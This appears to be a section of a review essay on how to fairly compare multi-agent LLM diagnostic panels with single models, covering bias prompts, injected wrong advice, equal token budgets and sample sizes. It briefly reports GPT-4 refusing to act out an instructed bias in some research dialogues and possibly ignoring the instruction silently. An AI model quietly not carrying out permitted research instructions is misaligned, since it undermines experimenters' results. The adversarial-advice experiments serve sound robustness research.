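The rise from 0% to 76% overstates the benefit of discussion, because the first score allowed one diagnosis and the second allowed two. Three human doctors worked on the same cases without discussion, and their score rose from 27% to 48% when the researchers also counted their alternative diagnoses. Ke and colleagues didn't test whether the first resident would have done nearly as well if simply asked for a second diagnosis.

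The choice of cases also favoured the sceptical agents. Every case had already misled its doctors, and the first resident was wrong every time, so an agent that objected was always right. In an ordinary set of cases, the same agent would often challenge correct answers, as in the adversarial debates on exam questions. We also can't draw conclusions about consultations from the study, since none of the agents could question a patient or order a test.

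### When the doctor's instructions contain the bias

Other researchers put the bias in the text the diagnosing model reads. BiasMedQA, from *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models* (2024), adds biasing statements to 1,273 US licensing-exam questions. GPT-4 was the most resistant of the six models tested. The journal version, *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, reports that accuracy fell by 10% to 26%, depending on the model. Three methods of countering the bias helped, but none restored the original accuracy. The paper predicts the problem will be worse in real patient interactions, which are more complex.

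AgentClinic's results for GPT-4 don't fit that prediction. When Schmidgall and colleagues instructed agents in the consultation to behave with a particular bias, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 52% to 48% at worst. They contrast this with its loss of 10.2 points on BiasMedQA. The drop in AgentClinic amounts to only about nine of 215 patients and could be due to chance. Mixtral, a weaker model, fell from 37% to 29%, losing about 22% of its correct diagnoses compared with about 8% for GPT-4.

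GPT-4 had fewer right answers to lose in the consultations, so its smaller loss there may not mean that consultations protect it from bias. If it started at about 75% on the written questions, as it did in Kim and colleagues' tests, a loss of 10.2 points would be about 14% of its right answers. That is still more than the 8% it lost in the consultations, but the gap is smaller than the gap in raw points. The wording of the biases could also matter, because a sentence added to an exam question can point to one of the listed wrong answers, and a consultation has no such list.

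Schmidgall and colleagues also found that GPT-4 refused to act out the bias in 25 of 215 dialogues. These refusals alone explain little of the difference. If the bias had no effect in those 25 dialogues, the loss in the other 190 would be about 4.5 points instead of 4. But GPT-4 may also have failed to follow the instruction in other dialogues without openly refusing, and the small fall in accuracy could then mean only that it didn't act out the bias.

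In *Modeling Cognitive and Implicit Biases in Multi-Agent Medical Systems for Clinical Diagnoses*, Hassan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found much larger losses in accuracy with GPT-4.1. Their doctor agent questioned a patient and could then consult a specialist agent. They gave the doctor one of 22 cognitive biases or 11 implicit biases, such as prejudice about a patient's race or weight. Accuracy fell by up to 32 percentage points with a cognitive bias and up to 24 with an implicit one.

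The study divides about 1,700 consultations among 34 experimental conditions and two sets of cases, so each result is based on only 25 patients. The 32-point fall on the MedQA cases, from 80% to 48%, means the doctor diagnosed 12 patients correctly instead of 20. Bandwagon bias, the tendency to follow the majority, is the bias closest to conformity. It reduced correct diagnoses from 20 to 17 on the MedQA cases and from 13 to 6 on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

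Accuracy was lower with every bias on both sets. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the comparisons on each set use the same 25-patient baseline. If the unbiased doctor did unusually well by chance, every bias would look harmful. Giving the doctor an irrelevant extra instruction would have helped separate the effect of the bias from the effect of any change to the prompt.

The bias instructions were also blunt. The one for premature closure told the doctor that it had quickly decided the patient had cancer and had "stopped considering other possibilities". A doctor that obeys this will miss most diseases that aren't cancer, even if it would resist wrong advice from a colleague.

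### Suggestions inserted during the consultation

*Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (Liu, Mehta and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to testing a mistaken colleague. The study used AgentClinic's instructions for the patient and the results agent, and adapted those for the doctor. Every agent ran on GPT-4.1. The doctor had ten turns with the patient and could then talk to a specialist for up to five turns. The specialist read the dialogue but had no separate access to the patient. After each turn, the doctor named its best current diagnosis.

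Another agent, which knew the correct diagnosis, played a human adviser. It inserted a right or wrong suggestion before one of the doctor's turns, either alone or with two or three sentences of reasoning. A suggestion without reasoning named a field and a group of diseases, such as dermatology and skin cysts for a patient with an epidermoid cyst. The right suggestions were therefore strong hints from an adviser that, unlike a real colleague, couldn't be mistaken.

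Liu and colleagues wanted to intervene where the doctor's reasoning was least stable. They ran all 214 MedQA-based cases without advice and measured how similar in meaning each diagnosis was to the one before it. They called the 10% of turns with the biggest changes "fault points". Many fell at turns 2 and 3, and at turn 11, when the specialist joined.

A fault point can mark a correction as well as an error. A doctor produces one by switching from angina to the correct diagnosis of pulmonary embolism, but produces none by staying with angina throughout. The doctor's accuracy after each turn, given in an appendix, rose at the turns where fault points were common, from 43.9% after the first turn to 52.3% after the third, and from 57.9% after the tenth to 61.2% after the eleventh. On average, the doctor's big changes of mind at these turns seem to have improved its diagnoses.

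Accuracy peaked at 64.0% at turn 12, when the doctor diagnosed 13 more patients correctly than at the end of the patient interview, even though the doctor ordered no tests while talking to the specialist. This is modest evidence that discussion can help after a consultation. But the paper doesn't make clear whether these runs included any inserted advice, and it has no comparison in which the doctor reconsiders the case alone.

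In the main experiment, the doctor scored 50% without advice. A correct suggestion raised this to 56%, or 60% with reasoning. A wrong suggestion lowered it to 48%, with or without reasoning. Liu and colleagues describe the doctor as equally sensitive to good and bad advice, but the gains were larger than the losses. The experiment apparently used 50 cases, so the wrong suggestions led to only one fewer correct diagnosis.

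Advice also affected how the doctor worked. Wrong suggestions led to more test requests and more disagreement with the specialist. After correct suggestions, the doctor was more likely to settle on a diagnosis early and sometimes skipped the specialist. That did little harm here because the adviser was right, but it would remove a useful check if a trusted adviser made a mistake.

### Early and late advice

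Wrong advice did much more harm in a smaller experiment on 25 patients. Each had one fault point during the patient interview and another during the discussion with the specialist, so Liu and colleagues could vary when the advice arrived. The doctor's accuracy without advice was 60%.

| Suggestion | During the patient interview | During the specialist discussion | During both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 60% | 76% |
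| Right, with reasoning | 64% | 52% | 60% |
| Wrong | 32% | 40% | 40% |
| Wrong, with reasoning | 32% | 48% | 36% |

Wrong advice during the interview reduced the number of correct diagnoses from 15 to 8. If it made seven correct diagnoses wrong and corrected none, a difference this large would occur by chance only about once in 64 times. The later discussion with a specialist evidently didn't undo the effect. When the wrong advice came during that discussion instead, 10 or 12 diagnoses were correct. This fits the idea that a doctor resists wrong advice better after questioning the patient, but the difference between early and late advice is only two to four patients. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe the specialist phase as more fragile.

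The early advice seems to have pushed the right diagnosis down the doctor's list without removing it. The correct disease was among the doctor's top five in 72% of cases, the same as without advice. In many of these cases, a colleague would only have needed to argue for a disease already on the list.

A larger experiment, with about 1,060 consultations across five conditions, also suggests that late advice is easier to resist. The adviser always spoke after the patient interview and before the specialist joined. Wrong advice did no measurable harm, and correct advice helped little. Accuracy was 25.4% without advice, 26.9% with wrong advice, and 29.7% with wrong advice and reasoning. It was 28.8% with correct advice and 30.2% with correct advice and reasoning.

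However, the late adviser named only a medical specialty, which is easier to ignore than a group of diseases. The paper also doesn't explain why accuracy without advice was 25.4% here when the same kind of system had scored 58% on the full set of cases. The doctor ordered only 0.8 tests per patient on average, so even at the end of the interview it had little beyond the history. A doctor with a D-dimer result and a CT scan might resist wrong advice much better, but we can't tell from this study.

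The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 40% from right advice and losses of up to 6% from wrong advice, but the table above shows a loss of 28 points. The gain seems to come from a comparison in which the doctor scored only 19% without advice. In the same comparison, wrong advice also raised accuracy, by 13 to 25 points. The table describes this as a test on 25 patients, but a score of exactly 19% is impossible with 25 patients because each counts for four points. The 19% probably comes from a different group of patients. If so, the 40% gain doesn't measure the effect of advice.

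### The same bias as an instruction and as advice

Liu and colleagues also reused nine of Hassan and colleagues' bias prompts word for word. This time the adviser received them and wrote a biased suggestion, which the doctor could reject. Both studies used GPT-4.1, MedQA-based cases and a similar consultation, so comparing them helps explain why the evidence on bias conflicts.

| Bias | Change when the doctor has the bias | Change when the adviser has it |
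|---|---|---|
| Premature closure | −32 points | −2 |
| Overconfidence | −24 | −6 |
| Judging by resemblance to a typical case | −16 | +2 |
| Confirmation | −12 | −2 |
| Status quo | −12 | −4 |
| Sunk cost | −12 | −4 |
| Availability | −8 | −4 |
| Anchoring | −4 | 0 |
| Omission | −4 | 0 |

The doctor lost an average of 13.8 points when the bias was in its own instructions and 2.2 points when it came from the adviser. The samples are small, and the 25 patients in the first study were probably easier than average, since the doctor scored 80% on them without a bias. But the difference is large and consistent enough to suggest that the prompt accounts for much of the conflict. A doctor told that it has stopped considering alternatives acts as if it has, while a doctor given a biased suggestion can weigh it against what the patient has said.

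The effect of bias also depends on the model. Mixtral lost more accuracy than GPT-4 in the same consultations, and when Hassan and colleagues tried a few biases on other models, the effects varied and some models occasionally did better with a bias. The evidence that the setting matters is weaker, because it rests mainly on GPT-4 losing less accuracy in AgentClinic than on BiasMedQA, and the two tests also differ in their prompts and answer format.

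### Advice that changes the questions

When a panel working on written cases defers to authority or overrules a correct minority, its answer changes. In a consultation, the doctor can also conform in the questions it asks while its stated diagnosis stays the same. The transcripts that Liu and colleagues print show both resistance and this conformity in questioning.

One patient had a rectal mass and daily bleeding. The adviser suggested diabetes three times, but the doctor kept asking about the mass and the bleeding. In another case, the adviser gave reasons for suspecting viral encephalitis in a confused, feverish and rigid patient. The doctor called this an important possibility but answered with a fact it had learned in the interview, that the patient had long taken haloperidol, an antipsychotic drug. It correctly diagnosed neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to such drugs.

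The third patient was a baby with a swollen abdomen who was feeding poorly. The adviser suggested an abdominal tumour, and the doctor asked about lumps, bruising and pallor. The doctor didn't pursue constipation or a delayed first stool, which would have pointed to Hirschsprung disease (a lack of nerve cells in part of the bowel), and it missed the diagnosis.

The doctor's questions about a tumour were sensible, and if the parent had reported a lump, changing the diagnosis to a tumour would have seemed justified by the new evidence. To detect this kind of conformity, researchers would have to compare the doctor's questions with those it asks the same patient when it hasn't received the advice.

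## What a fair comparison of panels and single models requires

Testing a doctor on the same patients with and without advice would show how the advice changes the doctor's questions. Similarly, having a single model and a panel diagnose the same patients would show the effect of deliberation. To learn whether the kind of test also matters, researchers would have to test both the model and the panel twice, once with the complete case and once in a consultation with the patient.

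### Four scores on the same cases

Suppose a single model and a panel running on that model got these invented scores:

| | Full information | Consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 80% | 60% |
| Panel | 82% | 68% |

The panel gains 2 points with full information and 8 points in consultation. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two gains:

*D* = (panel − single, in consultation) − (panel − single, with full information) = 8 − 2 = 6 points

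The panel helps more when it has to gather the evidence if *D* is positive, and less if *D* is negative. We get the same figure, 6 points, by comparing losses, since the single model loses 20 points by having to ask and the panel loses 14.

We can't answer the question from the consultation scores alone, because a panel that reads evidence more carefully will do better in any test. Subtracting the panel's gain with full information from its gain in consultations removes this general benefit.

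The subtraction works less well when the full-information score is near 100%. If a panel raises accuracy from 60% to 70% in consultation and from 90% to 93% with full information, *D* is 7 points, even though the panel removes a smaller share of the single model's errors in consultation (25%) than with full information (30%). On AgentClinic's MedQA cases, where GPT-5 scores 97.5% with full information, any panel that gained more than 2.5 points in consultation would have a positive *D*. Harder cases reduce this problem, and publishing all four scores lets readers calculate the gain in points or as a share of errors removed.

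The full-information condition should contain exactly what the consultation could have revealed. Ravenda and colleagues give the doctor the referral, the simulated patient's whole script and every test result on file, including images, but leave out the journal's discussion of the diagnosis. The same judge marks the answers from the full-information condition and the consultation. The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark couldn't easily provide all this information upfront, because its Gatekeeper invents some results only when a doctor orders the test.

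### The missing score

Sanghvi and colleagues published three of the four scores for MeDxAgent, but not the score for the four added agents with the complete case. GPT-4o scored 66.8% with the complete case. In consultation, the score was 52.8% without the four agents and 57.4% with them.

If that score were 66.8%, the agents would help only in consultation, and *D* would be 4.6 points. If it were 71.4%, they would help equally in both conditions, and *D* would be zero.

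The CRAFT-MD results are weak evidence that the agents also improve interpretation. The full system scored 66.5% in consultation, while the single model scored 65.5% when given the complete case. A consultation shouldn't reveal more than the complete case contains, so the agents may have made better use of the information they had. But the difference is only two of 200 patients. The same pattern appears with Grok-4.1 but not with DeepSeek-V3.2.

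Filling the gap would also mean deciding what counts as the same panel. If the panel were given the complete case, the evidence-gap agent would have no patient to question, and the summariser would receive a case that was already summarised. Any benefit these two agents provide only in consultation would raise *D*, even if it had nothing to do with deliberation.

AI Hospital lacks the same score because it gave all the facts to GPT-4 alone and never to a panel. None of the studies described so far reports all four scores for a panel that deliberates, and perhaps no published study does.

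MEDDxAgent comes closest to this comparison, although its diagnosis agent uses solved cases and does not debate. On respiratory diseases, GPT-4o gained 27 points from this agent in consultation. It also gained 27 points from the solved cases when it was given the patient's full details, so *D*, the difference between the two gains, is zero. With 100 patients, the exact match is partly luck, but it suggests that the solved cases mainly helped GPT-4o interpret evidence.

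### Giving both sides the same resources

A panel usually differs from a single model in several ways at once. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) lists more generated answers, longer inputs, an agent that merges opinions, different prompts and sometimes access to reference material. It also cites a large benchmark in which clinical agent systems were only moderately more accurate than single models but used over ten times as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

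Their own study has this problem too. They ran panels on eight models and compared each panel's final report with the opinion its leading specialist had written alone. The final reports scored higher on all five criteria that applied to both, but they drew on every specialist's opinion and up to five rounds of review, so extra computation could account for some of the gain.

| What to hold equal | What can happen otherwise |
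|---|---|
| Model | One stronger member accounts for the panel's gain |
| Prompts | Only the panel has instructions to list rival diagnoses or save money |
| Tokens | The panel gains from more reasoning, with or without discussion |
| Number of questions | Several doctors obtain more facts than one |
| Cost of tests | The panel gains accuracy by ordering more scans |
| Stopping rule | Only the panel has to reconsider before it finishes |
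| Answer format | One side can rule out options that the other never sees |

If a panel and a single model use equal numbers of tokens, they may ask unequal numbers of questions. Suppose a panel of five discusses every step of a 10-question consultation and uses 20,000 tokens, while a single model uses 4,000. Five independent consultations by the single model, followed by a vote, would also use 20,000 tokens. This is often the right comparison for a panel, especially one whose members each question the patient. But the single model would ask 50 questions across the five consultations and might order five sets of tests.

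When a panel shares one consultation, a stricter comparison would limit the single model to 10 questions as well. The single model could draft five possible questions at each step and choose one, then diagnose five times from the finished transcript and take the most common answer. If the panel still did better, the advantage would probably come from its members reading one another's views.

Before a program can count votes on free responses, it has to group different names for the same disease. When Nori and colleagues combine several MAI-DxO panels, they adjust the total cost for tests that more than one panel ordered. A fair comparison should make the same adjustment to the cost of a vote among independent consultations by o3.

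### Single agents at equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent and each group of agents the same total budget of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. The members of each group shared that group's budget. The questions were non-medical and required a model to connect several facts, as in finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace.

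| Thinking budget | Single agent | Debate | Different roles | Independent answers and a judge | Chain of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 29.0% | 37.0% | 36.3% | 28.0% | 36.4% |
| 1,000 tokens | 41.8% | 38.8% | 38.1% | 33.3% | 37.9% |
| 10,000 tokens | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 38.7% |

These are averages over four models and two sets of questions. A fifth kind of group, which divided the question into parallel subtasks, scored 39.9% at the largest budget. At 100 tokens, most groups did better than the single agent, but the models could hardly reason. The single agent led at 1,000 tokens, and by 10,000 most groups had nearly caught up.

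In one exception, debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored three to five points above the standard single agent on the harder set of questions at every budget of 500 tokens or more.

The budgets were upper limits, so actual use could differ. With a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 220 to 290 per question as a single agent and 480 to 570 as a chain of agents. The single agent was still more accurate despite using fewer tokens, which strengthens the finding. In another study, a similar difference could make a group of agents look better than it is, so researchers should report the tokens actually used.

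Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical argument. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent can read, and *M* the messages that agents write from *C*. By a theorem called the data processing inequality,

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

Here *I* is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The messages can't contain more information about the answer than the text the agents wrote them from. A single agent that used *C* perfectly would therefore do at least as well as an agent that saw only the messages.

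This argument applies to a written case, where the panel and the single agent start from the same *C*. In a consultation, *C* is the transcript, and the panel's discussion can change what goes into it. So even if single agents always outperformed panels when given full information, a panel could still do better in a consultation.

Real models also use what they read imperfectly. Tran and Kiela tested this with one model by damaging the text it received. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent did better than the chain of agents, but at 70% the chain did better. When they deleted tokens instead, the single agent was slightly ahead even at the highest level of deletion. Information missing because the doctor never asked for it is more like deleted text than randomly replaced text. This is a reason to doubt that discussion can make up for missing facts, although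 the experiment was not medical.

### Medical comparisons with unequal budgets

Two medical studies are more favourable to panels, but neither gave panels and single models equal budgets. In *One Panel Does Not Fit All*, self-consistency used about 19,000 tokens per patient note, ten times as many as a single agent, and scored barely higher. The study's own panel used 15,500 tokens and scored 87.5 on F1, a measure that balances missed diagnoses and wrong ones. A simple majority vote used 6,300 tokens and scored 85.8.

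*ClinicalAgents* (2026) reports an average score of 0.51 for its panel running on GPT-5.2, compared with 0.46 for a vote among seven runs of a simpler pipeline. The panel used about 22% as many tokens as the seven runs.

These results are evidence that a larger token budget doesn't explain every panel's gain, but they don't isolate the effect of discussion. Both papers test systems that their own authors designed, and the ClinicalAgents system has a memory component as well as several agents. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* attributes the weak result of self-consistency to drawing every sample from the same prompt. A better control would give the panel's role prompts to agents that don't communicate and count their votes.

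### How many cases a comparison needs

When two systems diagnose the same cases, only the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. Let *q* be the share of such cases and *n* the total number of cases. For a small difference, the 95% interval is roughly

±1.96 × √(*q*/*n*)

If the systems disagree in correctness on 20% of 300 cases, this gives 1.96 × √(0.20/300) = 0.051, or about ±5 points.

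Detecting a true difference *d* with 80% power, which means finding it in 80% of studies of that size, takes about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *q*/*d*²

Detecting a 3-point difference requires *n* = 7.84 × 0.20/0.03², or about 1,740 cases. This assumes that exactly one of the two systems is right on 20% of cases, which is plausible. Tran and Kiela tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,175 questions, both as a single agent and as a chain of agents. Only the single agent was right on 124 questions and only the chain was right on 72, for a total of 17%.

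The table applies the same assumption to the number of cases in some of the main studies.

| Study | Cases | 95% interval | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentAudit, per comparison | 100 | ±8.8 points | 12.5 points |
| Jang and colleagues, per task | 200 | ±6.2 | 8.9 |
| AgentClinic's MedQA cases | 215 | ±6.0 | 8.5 |
| Nori and colleagues | 304 | ±5.0 | 7.2 |
| Ravenda and colleagues | 1,000 | ±2.8 | 4.0 |
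| Sanghvi and colleagues | 4,421 | ±1.3 | 1.9 |

MAI-DxO's gain of about three points with o3 is well within the margin of error for 304 cases. The benefit could be real, but a study of this size would usually fail to detect a difference that small. Running each case several times would reduce random variation in the models' answers, but a larger and more varied set of cases would still be needed.

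*D* is harder to measure because it combines two differences. If the panel's gains in the two conditions vary independently from case to case, the variance doubles, and detecting a *D* of 3 points takes about 3,480 cases. MeDxBench has enough cases for this. If Sanghvi and colleagues ran their four agents on its complete cases, they could estimate *D* to within about 2 points, or slightly less precisely if they kept weighting the five datasets equally.

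### Finding out why accuracy changed

Even with all four scores, researchers would need records of the consultations to explain a difference. Fan and colleagues argue that an evaluation should determine, among other things, whether collaboration introduces independent evidence. Researchers could check this by measuring the share of key facts that each system obtains.

Counting all the facts a system collects is less useful than counting the key ones. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), models had up to 20 turns and scored 13 to 39 points lower than with a complete record. Kimi-K2.5 filled only 14% of the information categories but had the best consultation accuracy, 42%. HuatuoGPT filled 37% of the categories, and its accuracy was 36%. Researchers should list the key facts before the test.

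Researchers can also compare individual decisions. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) gives a model part of a reference consultation and checks its choice of the next examination against a list of key examinations. It draws 3,735 such decisions from 750 hospital cases. Researchers could give a panel and a single model the same evidence for each decision, so an early mistake wouldn't affect later decisions. But this method can't show whether a panel recovers from its own mistakes.

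Having the panel and the single model each diagnose from the other's transcript would help to separate skill at asking questions from skill at interpreting the answers. If the single model did as well as the panel when both read the panel's transcript, the panel's advantage would lie mainly in its questions.

The turn of commitment is the turn after which the leading diagnosis no longer changes. To find it, researchers need a diagnosis after every turn, preferably from a separate copy of the system, because stating a diagnosis in the dialogue might make the doctor hold on to it. They should also record when the consultation ends, because a panel that commits at turn 4 and stops at turn 15 may have spent eleven turns confirming its first idea.

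For each round of discussion, researchers can count the wrong answers corrected and the right answers abandoned, the quantities in the balance of revisions. In a consultation, they should also record whether new evidence came before each change. These are invented counts from 300 consultations:

| What came just before the change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A new answer or test result | 60 | 12 |
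| Only a colleague's message | 15 | 21 |

The changes add 42 correct diagnoses overall, but those that followed only a colleague's message reduce the number by six. A single model also revises its diagnosis after new results, so researchers would need its counts before crediting the panel with the gain in the first row. Some changes in the second row may still be justified, and a clinician could read the messages and count the justified ones separately.
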